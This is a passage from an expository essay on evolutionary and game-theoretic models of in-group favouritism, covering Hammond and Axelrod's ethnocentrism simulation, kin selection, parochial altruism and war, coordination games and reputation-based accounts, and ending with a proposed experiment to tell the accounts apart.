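| Cost of 2 points | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Two colours | 69.4% | 78.1% |
| Eight colours | 79.1% | 71.7% |
| Mutation rate of 0.25% | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| Mutation rate of 1% | 67.1% | 69.0% |

Halving or doubling the width of the grid or the rate of immigration made less difference, and the ethnocentric share stayed between 70% and 79%. Axelrod and Hammond write that at least two-thirds of agents were ethnocentric under all these changes, but their table shows a share of 61.8% when the cost of helping was doubled. Although that is still well above 25%, the cost of helping matters more than they suggest.

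More colours produced more ethnocentric agents but slightly less help, presumably because agents had more neighbours of other colours. More mutation reduced both ethnocentrism and help, probably because it kept introducing selfish agents into regions where everyone else helped.

Even when agents misjudged whether a neighbour had their own colour 10% of the time, more than two-thirds were still ethnocentric, and they gave help on 69% of occasions. Axelrod and Hammond contrast this with tit for tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which works badly with even rare mistakes unless players add some forgiveness. One mistaken refusal can start a long series of retaliations between two players using tit for tat. In this model, a mistake affects only one meeting, because agents do not remember it.

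The result also does not depend on starting with an empty grid. When Axelrod and Hammond started with a full grid that had no ethnocentric agents, the outcome was virtually the same.

### What happens at a border

At first, immigrants are scattered across an almost empty grid. An immigrant that helps its own colour soon has offspring beside it that share its colour and strategy, and they help one another. Its region therefore grows faster than a selfish immigrant's. Being ethnocentric rather than humanitarian makes little difference at this stage, because few agents have neighbours of another colour. Hartshorn reports that humanitarians even dominate for a while.

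The difference appears when regions of different colours meet. Hammond and Axelrod give the example of an empty site beside two ethnocentric agents of one colour and two selfish agents of another, any of which could fill it with offspring. One of the ethnocentric agents exchanges help with two neighbours of its own colour, which raises its chance of reproducing by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 percentage points, from 12% to 16%. The selfish agents stay at 12% because neither their selfish neighbours nor the ethnocentric agents across the border help them. The two sides treat each other the same way, so the ethnocentric agent's advantage comes from the help it gets from its own colour.

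The same arithmetic works for the other strategies. Suppose the border is straight, and each agent along it has three neighbours of its own colour and strategy and one neighbour across the border. Their chances of reproducing are:

| Strategy across the border | Ethnocentric agent | Agent facing it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 18% | 12% |
| Humanitarian | 21% | 17% |
| Traitorous | 21% | 11% |
| Ethnocentric | 18% | 18% |

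Humanitarians get as much help from their own region as ethnocentric agents do, but they also help the ethnocentric agents across the border, who give nothing in return. An ethnocentric region therefore tends to expand against a region of another colour that uses any other strategy.

Free riders of the same colour are a greater threat. A selfish red mutant surrounded by ethnocentric red agents has a 24% chance of reproducing, while an ethnocentric agent surrounded by its own kind has 20%. The mutant's offspring settle beside it, so selfish agents increasingly neighbour one another and receive less help. Once they have replaced the helpers around them, their chance falls to 12%, while any ethnocentric blue agents across the border have 18%, so the blue region expands into the red one. Free riders therefore spread among ethnocentric agents of their own colour until ethnocentric agents of another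 colour replace them.

The model can overcome the objection that a marker stops identifying helpers once free riders carry it. In *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004) found that this works only if offspring stay close to their parents, in which case same-colour neighbours are often close relatives.

### When discrimination sustains cooperation

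Hammond and Axelrod also ran the model without visible colours, so that an agent had to help all its neighbours or none. When helping took the standard 1 point from the helper, agents helped about as often without colours (75.3% of occasions) as with them (74.2%). When it took 2 points, however, they helped on 14.0% of occasions without colours and 56.1% with them.

The arithmetic at the border between helpers and selfish agents suggests why. Without colours, a helper on a straight border helps all four neighbours and receives help from three. At the standard cost, its chance of reproducing is 12% + 9% − 4% = 17%. The selfish agent opposite receives help from one neighbour and has a 15% chance, so the helpers gain ground. Doubling the cost lowers the helper's chance to 13% and leaves the selfish agent's at 15%, so the helpers lose ground.

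If the two regions have different colours and the helpers are ethnocentric, they do not help across the border, so they avoid that cost and the selfish agents lose the benefit. At the doubled cost, the ethnocentric agent then has a 15% chance of reproducing and the selfish agent has 12%, so discrimination reverses the outcome at the border.

More generally, let *b* be the benefit of receiving help and *c* the cost of giving it. A helper who cannot discriminate gains 3*b* − 4*c* on such a border, and the selfish agent gains *b*. The helper does better if *c* is less than half of *b*. This calculation ignores uneven borders and competition for space within each region, but its result is close to what Hammond and Axelrod found in their simulations. Without colours, helpers made up at least half the population as long as the cost was no more than 47% of the benefit. Adding colours raised the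 limit to 78%.

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a later study of the same model, disputes the link between ethnocentrism and cooperation, reporting that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed. Hammond and Axelrod's figures for the standard cost of helping don't show that groups increase cooperation either, since agents cooperated just as much without colours. Their argument that discrimination supports cooperation therefore rests on cases where the cost of helping is high. Even at the standard cost, though, most agents evolve to be ethnocentric. A strategy can spread because it does well against its rivals, without making the population as a whole more cooperative.

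### Withholding help and fighting outsiders

In Hammond and Axelrod's model, "defection", a term from papers on the prisoner's dilemma, means refusing to help, not attacking. The agent keeps its 1 point and its neighbour does not receive 3. An ethnocentric agent treats outsiders as a selfish agent treats everyone, by refusing to help them.

Axelrod and Hammond chose this definition after reviewing research in which in-group favouritism and hostility to outsiders appeared to be uncorrelated. They decided to model only the favouritism. An ethnocentric region can still crowd out its neighbours by filling empty sites sooner.

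In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) try to explain why people risk their lives to fight outsiders. Their model has 20 groups of 26 people, based on estimates for human foragers before about 7,000 years ago. People have no markers and belong to whichever group they live in. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Children inherit the two traits separately, so the model does not assume that altruists are parochial.

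Within a group, each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. The altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up, so people who contribute nothing do better than altruists in the same group. Parochial people are also at a disadvantage when two groups meet peacefully, because each tolerant person gains from every tolerant person in the other group and parochial people gain nothing. Without war, both altruism and parochialism tend to disappear.

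In every generation, each group meets another. The probability that the meeting is hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. If 40% of one group and 70% of the other are tolerant, that probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Hostility ends the benefits of exchange but does not always lead to war.

Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, because the others are either friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk death for their group. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, since evenly matched groups avoid fights. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second are fighters, that probability is 0.3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, the other group also loses a share of its remaining members equal to 2.5 times the difference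 in fighter shares, or 75% in this example. Children of the winning group then settle the empty places.

Choi and Bowles calculate that, even after counting his share of the victory, a fighter would have substantially more surviving children if he became tolerant, stopped being altruistic or did both. Fighters still spread because wars mostly occur between unequal groups, and the group with more fighters tends to win. The benefits of victory therefore go disproportionately to other fighters, whose children replace the losers.

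In their simulations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruistic and about 15% were parochial. Only 4% were both, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people had each trait, two-thirds of the population were fighters, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and it could also move back.

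The warlike state could persist without constant killing. War killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Wars were most frequent when 40% to 70% of people were fighters. Above 70%, most groups had similar numbers of fighters and so had less reason to attack.

Choi and Bowles conclude that altruism and parochialism could have evolved together under conditions in which neither would have survived alone. Altruism depends on the wars that parochial people provoke, and parochial people gain from conflict only if enough of them are willing to fight. Larger groups and more migration weaken this process because they make groups more alike, which makes wars rarer and less decisive. They caution that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and they claim only that a genetic disposition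 to war, if one exists, could have evolved this way.

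## What the simulated favouritism depends on: kinship, space and the choice of game

Hammond and Axelrod's agents have a colour and a place on a grid, and most evolve to help only agents of their own colour. Rerunning the simulation without the grid, or without the colours, shows how much each contributes to this favouritism.

### Removing the grid and the colours

If agents have no colours and meet at random, helping almost disappears. With four meetings per period, the same number as on a full grid, an average of 3.4% of agents help. Putting these colourless agents on the grid, with offspring beside their parents, raises the share to 80%.

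Colours without a grid do much less. When coloured agents meet four random partners per period, the population divides as follows:

| Number of colours | Help no one | Help only other colours | Help only own colour | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 85.9% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| Two | 89.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

With four colours, ethnocentric agents are three times as common as traitorous ones, but only because they help fewer partners. If the colours are equally common, an ethnocentric agent helps one partner in four and a traitorous agent helps three in four. With two colours, both kinds help half of their partners, and the two strategies are about equally common. Selection among strangers therefore favours helping fewer partners, whatever their colour.

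Meeting their own colour more often is not enough to make ethnocentrism common among agents, either. With four colours and no grid, 16% of agents are ethnocentric when each same-colour partner is three times as likely to be picked as each partner of another colour. The share is only 11% when same-colour partners are ten times as likely to be picked. A selfish red agent meets red helpers just as often as a helpful red agent does, so sorting by colour does not bring helpers together.

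The neighbourhoods on the grid also have to be small. Ethnocentric agents do best with six neighbours, when they make up 77% of the population. With sixteen, they are no more common than selfish agents. Neighbourhoods can be slightly larger on a "small-world" network, where most links join nearby agents and a few lead to distant ones. Even in the most favourable of these networks, ethnocentric agents are no longer the most common type when agents have more than about twenty neighbours.

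### Offspring beside their parents

On the grid, agents meet the same neighbours repeatedly, and their offspring settle next to them. Kaznatcheev and Shultz separated these effects in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It* (2011) by keeping agents on the grid but placing each newborn in a random cell. They ran this version and the original, each with and without colours, at six ratios of benefit to cost.

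Cooperation never took hold when newborns went to random cells, with or without colours. When newborns stayed near their parents, cooperation emerged and peaked at about the same level whether or not agents had colours. Repeated meetings therefore don't explain why helping was worthwhile, which makes sense because the agents have no memory.

Colours began to matter after about 300 periods, when the grid had filled up. Cooperation then declined in the runs without colours but held up in the runs with them. The gap in cooperation between the two grew to more than 40 percentage points when the benefit was twice the cost, but was less than 10 when the benefit was four times the cost. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that colours maintain cooperation without creating it.

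*The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, which reports more cooperation without groups than with them, reaches a similar conclusion about space. Small changes to where offspring settle greatly affect how likely ethnocentrism is to evolve. For it to evolve, the neighbours who meet must also be close relatives.

### How well colour indicates kinship

Every agent descends from some immigrant, so two agents can be counted as kin if they have the same immigrant ancestor. In the standard simulation, pairs of neighbours divide as follows:

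| | Same colour | Different colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Kin** | 71.2% | 3.5% |
| **Not kin** | 8.7% | 16.6% |

About 75% of an agent's neighbours are kin, and about 43% are its own parent or offspring. Among neighbours of the same colour, 89% are kin. These relatives are clones apart from rare mutations, so they are much more alike than human relatives.

Colour is a fairly accurate marker of kinship in this simulation, although Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen had called such markers "weak and potentially deceptive indicators". An ethnocentric agent refuses to help the 20% of its neighbours who have a different colour. Most of these neighbours are unrelated to it, and it refuses fewer than 5% of its kin. Only 11% of its help goes to non-kin, compared with a quarter of a humanitarian's.

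Ethnocentrism loses its advantage if colours stop indicating kinship. Normally, an offspring has a 0.5% chance of changing colour. When this chance reaches about 30%, humanitarians become more common than ethnocentric agents. At 60%, even traitorous agents overtake ethnocentric ones, because many relatives have other colours. Humanitarians also win if ethnocentric agents mistake half of their own-colour neighbours for outsiders.

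### Hamilton's rule on the grid

These figures suggest that the favouritism evolves by kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*. Here the cost *c* is 1 and the benefit *b* is 3, so relatedness *r* must exceed one third. Kaznatcheev and Shultz express the same threshold in terms of strains, which are groups of agents with the same colour and strategy. When the benefit is three times the cost, a strain gains from helping only if at least one in three recipients belongs to it.

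As a rough approximation, let *r* be the probability that a neighbour is kin. The value of helping to the helper's own lineage is then *rb* − *c*:

| Recipient | Probability of being kin | 3*r* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any neighbour | 0.75 | +1.24 |
| Same colour | 0.89 | +1.67 |
| Different colour | 0.17 | −0.48 |

Helping every neighbour is worthwhile, but the ethnocentric strategy of helping only those of the same colour is better, because help to other colours falls below the threshold. The approximation is rough because *r* strictly measures how much more alike two agents are than a random pair from the population, and because some kin have mutated into free riders.

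It also predicts too much helping. If *r* were 0.75, colourless agents should help until the cost reached 75% of the benefit. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulations, colourless helpers lost their majority when the cost passed 47% of the benefit.

Competition for space is one likely reason. A neighbour who receives help has more offspring, and these may take sites that the offspring of the helper or of another relative would have filled. Help then benefits one relative partly at the expense of others.

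A simple extension of the rule includes this loss. An act of help lowers the helper's expected number of offspring by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, a total increase of *b* − *c*. If there is no spare room, other agents must have that many fewer offspring. Let *d* be the helper's relatedness to the agents who lose out. Helping then benefits the helper's lineage only if

*rb* − *c* − *d*(*b* − *c*) > 0

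With *r* = 0.75, this becomes 1.25 − 2*d* > 0, so *d* must be below 0.625. If the agents who lose out are as closely related to the helper as the recipient is, then *d* = *r* and the left side becomes −*c*(1 − *r*). This is negative unless everyone is identical, so selection does not favour helping, however large the benefit.

This extreme case would apply deep inside a crowded region whose agents descend from a single immigrant. It applies much less on an open grid, where offspring displace nobody, or at a border, where they may displace strangers. The standard simulation lies in between, since agents occupy about 1,600 of the 2,500 sites.

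Crowding could also help explain why cooperation without colours grows at first and declines once the grid is full. But the grid fills at about the same time as regions of helpers and selfish agents begin to collide, and Kaznatcheev and Shultz note that their simulations do not separate the two effects.

### Competition with agents that recognise kin

If colour works because it indicates kinship, an agent that recognises kin more accurately should do even better. Adding two strategies to the simulation tests this. One type of agent helps only kin and the other helps only non-kin, and both ignore colour. They identify kin by a family marker that passes from parent to offspring and, like colour, has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Agents that help only kin take over:

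| Strategy | Share of population |
|---|---|
| Helps only kin | 76.2% |
| Helps only own colour | 16.4% |
| Helps everyone | 2.8% |
| Helps no one | 2.0% |
| Helps only other colours | 1.3% |
| Helps only non-kin | 1.3% |

Ethnocentric agents catch up as the number of colours increases, because unrelated agents are less likely to share a colour. With 36 colours, the gap between the two strategies is about ten percentage points. If every immigrant brought a new colour, each colour would correspond to one family.

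Agents that recognise kin can also do well without the grid. When all agents meet at random, 39% help only kin, 36% help no one and 12% are ethnocentric, helping only their own colour. If births and deaths are ten times rarer, so that agents live longer and payoffs from meetings matter more, the share that helps only kin rises to 64% and the ethnocentric share falls to 4%. Colour is therefore a useful substitute for kin recognition on the grid but a poor one when agents meet at random.

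### Why humanitarians lose

Kinship explains why agents help, but it does not by itself explain why ethnocentric agents beat humanitarians, who also help their kin. The two main explanations are that ethnocentric agents are better at holding back selfish agents, as Hammond and Axelrod emphasised, and that they gain by accepting help from humanitarians of other colours and giving none in return.

Restricting which strategies can appear makes it possible to compare these explanations. At the standard cost and benefit, the average numbers of agents at the end are:

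| Strategies allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanitarian and selfish | 1,517 humanitarian, 143 selfish |
| Ethnocentric and selfish | 1,414 ethnocentric, 157 selfish |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 1,369 ethnocentric, 257 humanitarian |

Humanitarians do badly only when ethnocentric agents are present. Against selfish agents, they do as well as ethnocentric agents do, so weakness against free riders cannot explain why they lose. In a statistical analysis of 50 runs with all four strategies, changes in the number of selfish agents explained essentially none of the link between the rise of ethnocentric agents and the decline of humanitarians.

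This fits the kin-selection explanation, because humanitarians are usually unrelated to the neighbours they help across a colour border. Kaznatcheev and Shultz prefer to describe this as a gain for ethnocentric agents rather than a special weakness of humanitarians, because cooperation also declines in runs without colours, where there are no ethnocentric agents to suppress it.

The results are less clear when the cost of helping is high relative to the benefit. Hammond and Axelrod's colourless agents helped on only 14% of occasions when the cost was 2 and the benefit 3. Yet in runs with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.5, selfish agents did not dominate humanitarians. The ratio is the same, but the payoffs are half as large, so selection against helpers is weaker. The size of the payoffs, as well as their ratio, therefore seems to affect whether humanitarians need colours to survive free riders.

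### Is this still ethnocentrism?

Critics argue that the simulation does not explain why people favour strangers from their own group, including strangers who share only an arbitrary label with them. Hammond and Axelrod's agents interact with only a few neighbours, most of whom are near copies of themselves. A person in such a small circle could recognise each relative individually and would hardly need a marker.

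Axelrod and Hammond were open about the role of kinship, and their 2004 paper with Grafen presented the mechanism as a form of kin selection. Defenders of the model argue that its local interactions are realistic. Many animals live near their relatives, early humans probably moved around less than people do now, and physical closeness still affects who becomes friends. They add that the agents need very little intelligence, because they only have to tell their own colour from the others.

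Both sides therefore accept that the model depends on offspring staying close to their parents, but they disagree about whether favouritism that evolved among relatives can explain favouritism between strangers. It could if people first evolved to rely on markers among kin and later applied this habit more widely, but the simulation includes only the first stage.

### Changing the game

The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong game. In *What situations breed ingroup favouritism?*, published in Atlas of Science, Fredrik Jansson summarises his 2015 model of favouritism between strangers in several types of game. He reports that favouritism does not evolve in the prisoner's dilemma but does in coordination games, especially stag hunts, and in anti-coordination games, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other.

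One of Jansson's examples of coordination is whether to talk to a stranger on a bus. Two people from the same group may both expect a conversation, while two people from different groups may stay silent even though both would have liked to talk.

The stag hunt from the first section shows why it might be easier to cooperate within a group, even if the groups are arbitrary and nobody is related. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and people can act differently towards each group and copy others who do better.

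Within a group, stag hunting spreads if more than two thirds of the members hunt stags at the start, because above that share it has a higher payoff than hunting hares. If every initial share is equally likely, this happens one time in three. In encounters between two groups, stag hunting spreads in each group only if more than two thirds of the other group hunt stags in those encounters.

If people copy others in proportion to the difference in payoffs, the starting points that lead to stag hunting are separated from those that lead to hare hunting by the curve

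*x* + *y* = *x*² + *xy* + *y*²

In the stag hunt, about 26% of starting points lie on the stag side between groups, compared with 33% within a group. Cooperation is therefore somewhat more likely to become established within groups than between them. In the pure coordination game, where the threshold is one half, the two probabilities are equal, so this mechanism creates no bias.

Jansson illustrates anti-coordination with two groups, X and Y, and a last piece of cake. When members of different groups meet, the member of X takes the cake and the member of Y gives way to avoid a fight. Two members of X cannot both rely on the other to give way, so each must sometimes offer the cake. Members of X therefore treat each other better than they treat members of Y.

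But in this example members of Y do the opposite, since they always give way to X and only sometimes to each other. If the groups are equally large, people give way to outsiders half the time on average, so there is an average in-group bias only if they give way to members of their own group more often than that. Jansson reports such an average bias in his model, but one group could still be systematically favouring outsiders.

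These results concern strangers. The choice of game seems to matter less on the grid, where neighbours are mostly kin. Kaznatcheev and Shultz cite earlier simulations in which ethnocentrism evolved in a variety of games.

### Groups that people can join and leave

*Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) reports that Jansson's negative result for the prisoner's dilemma holds only when there are few groups. A 2012 model shows how much the number of groups can matter when people can change groups.

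In *Evolution of in-group favoritism*, Fu, Tarnita and colleagues divide a population into *M* groups. Everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone else, so there is no grid and no bias towards meeting one's own group. Each person has one probability of helping members of their own group and another of helping outsiders. People copy both the strategy and the group of someone who is doing well, but occasionally adopt a random strategy or join a random group.

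Groups of helpers do well and so attract members. Free riders eventually exploit them, but other groups can form in the meantime. If people almost never join a random group, everyone ends up in the same one and free riders face no competition. If people join random groups too often, membership no longer indicates how someone behaves. A moderate rate of random joining therefore works best.

Fu and colleagues derive an exact condition for large populations in which new strategies are rare and payoffs have only a small effect on who is copied. Let ν be the population size multiplied by the probability of joining a random group. Selection most favours people who always help their own group and never help outsiders if

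*b*/*c* > [ν(ν + 2)² + *M*(ν² + 3ν + 3)] / [(*M* − 1)ν(ν + 2)]

Choosing the best value of ν for each number of groups gives these minimum ratios:

| Number of groups | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

A benefit of three times the cost, as on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, would be enough with ten groups but not with four.

Favouritism evolves more easily in a weaker form, in which people help insiders more than outsiders but help both less than half the time. With four groups and ν = 2, the condition for this weaker form to evolve holds at any ratio of benefit to cost. Evidence that people favour their own group therefore does not necessarily mean that groups have made them cooperative.

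Favouritism in this model still depends on something similar to kinship, although no families live side by side. People copy a strategy and a group together, so members of a group tend to have learned from the same successful person. This shared source plays the same role as common ancestry on the grid.

### Fixed ethnicity and changeable culture

In Fu and colleagues' model, people can change groups. Many ethnic markers, such as a native accent, are much harder to change. Hales and Edmonds give each of 1,000 agents a fixed ethnic marker and a cultural tag, such as a style of dress, that the agent can change. They wanted to know whether agents would come to discriminate by ethnicity within a single generation.

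Agents can define their in-group by ethnicity, by cultural tag, by both or by neither. They have separate rules for helping insiders and outsiders. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 0.2. Agents choose partners from their own in-group if they can, but compare payoffs with agents from the whole population. If another agent has a higher payoff, they copy everything about it except its ethnicity.

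With two equally large ethnic groups, agents helped in about 92% of meetings. About 80% of agents defined their in-group by cultural tag alone, 20% by both tag and ethnicity, and almost none by ethnicity alone. About 40% of help went to agents of the other ethnic group, compared with the 50% expected if ethnicity made no difference.

Cooperation depended on a constant turnover of cultural groups. A new group began when an agent changed its tag, and grew if its members helped one another. Free riders then appeared and spread, and exploited members copied more successful agents elsewhere. No group lasted more than 500 cycles. Cooperation survived because agents changed tags ten times as often as they changed other traits, so new groups formed faster than free riders could ruin old ones. Nettle and Dunbar's dialects also had to change quickly for cooperation to survive.

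Agents cannot escape free riders this way when the marker is fixed, because they cannot abandon an ethnicity that free riders share. Ethnicity mattered only when it combined with a cultural tag. If a small new group happened to consist of agents of one ethnicity, excluding the other ethnicity did not harm it at first, so it could grow as quickly as a group that used only the cultural tag. Agents of the other ethnicity later joined by copying its members, and the group then split into two sets that did not help each other.

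This process produced unpredictable periods in which most agents discriminated by ethnicity, sometimes followed by a return to helping across ethnic lines. The share of agents that took ethnicity into account fell from about 20% with two ethnic groups to 4% with four and 2% with eight. In Fu and colleagues' model, more groups strengthen favouritism. The difference is that agents can found and join groups in that model but cannot change ethnicity in this one.

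Hales and Edmonds had to build a preference for meeting in-group members and a high rate of tag changes into their model. They describe it as a thought experiment and acknowledge that real groups often make it difficult to join or leave. Their results show that ethnic discrimination can appear quickly without an inherited preference for one's own ethnicity, but not that real outbreaks of discrimination happen this way.

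### From the models to human history

*Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism* (2015), a review of mathematical models, concludes that favouritism "is not easily realized on its own in theory", though it can evolve under some conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a visible marker, or tag, is not enough by itself, and something else must bring helpers together more often than chance would. Offspring can settle beside their parents, people can copy another person's strategy and group membership together, or helpers can move to new tags before free riders catch up.

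Genetic inheritance alone probably never gave human families the conditions on the grid, where agents' relatives are near clones. Even if all humans with the same marker were first cousins (*r* = 1/8), help would have to give the recipient more than eight times what the helper lost. Competition between relatives for land or food could raise that figure. Markers would also have been useful only where people had too many relatives to recognise individually but still met them often.

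Cultural inheritance makes the models more plausible. Someone who copies a successful neighbour's marker and way of treating others can be a near clone of that neighbour in the traits that matter, whatever their ancestry. But if people can choose what to copy, they can copy the marker without the help that disadvantages the helper. Hales and Edmonds think cooperation would be unlikely to emerge in their model, or in the earlier ones, if agents could do this.

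The coordination games avoid this problem because a player gains nothing by faking a marker in pure coordination, and favouritism can evolve between unrelated strangers. This makes the coordination account easier to support in theory, but whether it is historically correct depends on which games people played with strangers, how they learned and how often people who shared their marker were relatives. The simulations provide no evidence on these points.

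## Predictions on which the accounts differ, and where they coincide

Researchers cannot determine from the simulations which account is historically correct, so they have to look at how people behave now, and this helps only in situations where the two accounts predict different behaviour. A useful first step in finding these situations is to ask whether people favour insiders because they care more about them or because they expect something of them.

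### Preferences and beliefs

Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, distinguish two motives for favouring insiders, preferences and beliefs. A preference is a desire for some outcome, such as an insider being better off. A belief is an expectation about something uncertain, usually what the other player will do. Someone who gives money to an insider may want the insider to have it or may expect insiders to return the favour, and the gift looks the same in both cases.

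Economic games can partly separate the two accounts. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result, so expectations about the recipient's behaviour should not matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may give out of concern for the partner, because they expect the partner to give, or both.

The coordination account attributes favouritism to beliefs about partners' conventions. Hammond and Axelrod's agents have no beliefs and only follow an inherited rule. The closest human equivalent of that rule is a preference for insiders' welfare. Favouritism in a dictator game is therefore better evidence for parochial cooperation than for coordination, as long as beliefs about the partner don't affect choices in the game.

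The boys in Tajfel's experiments received points as well as giving them. According to Everett and colleagues, Rabbie and colleagues argued that a boy could favour his own group because he expected its other members to do the same.

The distinction between preferences and beliefs is not always clear. People who think outsiders are dishonest may be less inclined to help them, even when they expect nothing in return from anyone. Everett and colleagues count this reluctance as a preference because the person is not calculating a return, although it depends on a belief about outsiders.

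### Bounded generalised reciprocity

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed a third explanation, called bounded generalised reciprocity. In this theory, people favour their group because they expect help to be returned within it and fear a bad reputation there. Any member of the group can return the help, not just the person who received it. According to the theory, people evolved to treat groups this way by default, so they may do so even in a group that an experimenter has just created.

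Imagawa (2026) and three colleagues explain that, on this theory, people approach a prisoner's dilemma with an insider as if it were an assurance game, in which giving is best if the partner gives too. A small change to the gift game from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose a player who keeps the gift while an insider gives loses *L* in future help from the group, but refusing someone who also refuses does no damage. With *L* = 2, the player's payoffs are:

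| | Partner gives | Partner does not give |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 1 | −1 |
| **Do not give** | 0 | 0 |

If the partner gives with probability *p*, giving is the better choice when *pL* > 1, which here means *p* is above one half. The player therefore needs both a reputation to lose and an expectation that insiders give.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is therefore that favouritism in a dilemma requires both players to know that they share a group. A partner who doesn't know this has no reason to give more than usual, or to think that someone who refuses has failed a fellow member. *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* reports the predicted pattern even among players who already knew that their partner had cooperated, which suggests that reputation matters separately from the fear of being exploited.

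*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) shows that reputations can produce favouritism even if people ignore group membership when deciding whom to help. In the model, donors help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Each group has one observer, who judges every donor, occasionally makes a mistake, and shares the verdicts only within the group. Under a rule called stern judging, donors earn a good reputation by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite.

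If one observer wrongly labels someone as bad, members of that observer's group refuse to help this person. Other groups still consider the person good, so they judge those refusals as bad, and the disagreement spreads. In the model's solution for stern judging, nearly everyone has a good reputation within their own group, but only half the population has a good reputation with any other group. People therefore almost always help insiders but help outsiders only half the time. If the groups pooled their information, the favouritism would disappear.

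### The predictions compared

In the table below, "stated" marks a prediction that researchers have made explicitly for an account, and "derived" marks one that follows from the payoffs or assumptions of the account's models.

| Situation | Coordination | Parochial cooperation | Bounded generalised reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination game, partner's convention hidden | Favours insiders (stated) | No favouritism (derived) | No favouritism (derived) |
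| Costly giving | No favouritism (derived) | Favours insiders (stated) | Favours insiders if both know they share a group (stated) |
| Partner's convention announced | Favouritism vanishes (derived) | Favouritism in giving remains (derived) | Favouritism in giving remains (derived) |
| Person fluent in both conventions | Favouritism vanishes (derived) | Favouritism in giving remains (derived) | Favouritism in giving remains (derived) |
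| Helping becomes more costly | No effect (derived) | Favouritism rises, then falls (derived) | Favouritism falls once the cost exceeds the expected loss of future help (derived) |
| Outsider compared with a stranger of unknown group | Treated worse (derived) | Treated worse, or equally if helping is costly (derived) | Treated equally (stated) |
| Only one player knows the groups | Favouritism remains (derived) | Favouritism remains (derived) | Favouritism vanishes (stated) |

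The first coordination prediction comes from McElreath and colleagues. The payoffs compared earlier showed why an announcement should make the marker irrelevant.

People who can switch conventions without loss have no reason to prefer their own group, even if they can only guess a partner's convention from the marker. In the example of two merged groups, they can follow whichever convention usually goes with the partner's marker. They will then match 82% of the time with insiders and outsiders alike, as long as the partner does not switch too.

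People who know only one convention should rank strangers of unknown group below insiders and above outsiders, because such a stranger is equivalent to a partner chosen at random. Bounded generalised reciprocity predicts no difference between outsiders and strangers of unknown group, because neither is known to belong to the group within which people expect help to be returned.

Hammond and Axelrod's agents always see their neighbours' colours, so the parochial-cooperation prediction about unknown strangers has to be calculated separately. On the grid, 89% of same-colour neighbours and 17% of other neighbours were kin. A stranger who is equally likely to be the same colour or a different one therefore has a 53% chance of being kin. By the rough version of Hamilton's rule used earlier, agents should help such a stranger if the cost is less than 53% of the benefit. If the cost is higher, they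 should refuse to help unknown strangers as well as outsiders.

The same figures suggest that when the cost of helping is below 17% of the benefit, everyone is worth helping. Between 17% and 89%, only insiders are worth helping, and above 89% no one is. Favouritism should therefore appear as the cost rises past 17% and disappear as it nears 89%. The simulations are consistent with the second half of this prediction, since doubling the cost reduced the ethnocentric share from 76% to 62%. They barely test the first half, because the lowest cost that Hammond and Axelrod tried, half the standard one, was right at the 17% threshold.

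A pure coordination game involves the value of matching, δ, but not the payoff a helper gives up. In the merged groups, a partner with the same marker is worth 0.64δ more than one with the other marker, so the preference for same-marker partners should be stronger when a mismatch lowers payoffs more.

### An experiment that separates them

One experiment could test several of these predictions. The experimenter gives each participant a green or yellow badge at random and separately trains them to follow convention A or B. Participants don't learn whether badges and conventions are related.

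In the coordination game, a participant earns 2 points for matching a partner's convention and 1 for a mismatch. The participant says how much they would pay to have a partner with their own badge rather than the other one. In the giving game, the participant can give up 1 point so that a recipient, who can do nothing in return, gets 2. The recipient knows the giver's badge. In each game, the experimenter either announces the other person's convention or keeps it hidden.

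In the coordination game, the experimenter should record the partners' choices in advance and pay the partners a fixed sum. If partners also earned a bonus for matching, someone who simply wanted insiders to have more money would choose an insider so that the insider would get the bonus.

The accounts then predict the following:

| Condition | Coordination | Parochial cooperation | Bounded generalised reciprocity |
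|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, convention hidden | Pays for a partner with the same badge | Ignores the badge | Ignores the badge |
| Coordination game, convention announced | Chooses by convention | Chooses by convention | Chooses by convention |
| Giving game, convention hidden | Gives equally | Gives more to the same badge | Gives more to the same badge |
| Giving game, convention announced | Gives equally | Gives more to the same badge | Gives more to the same badge |

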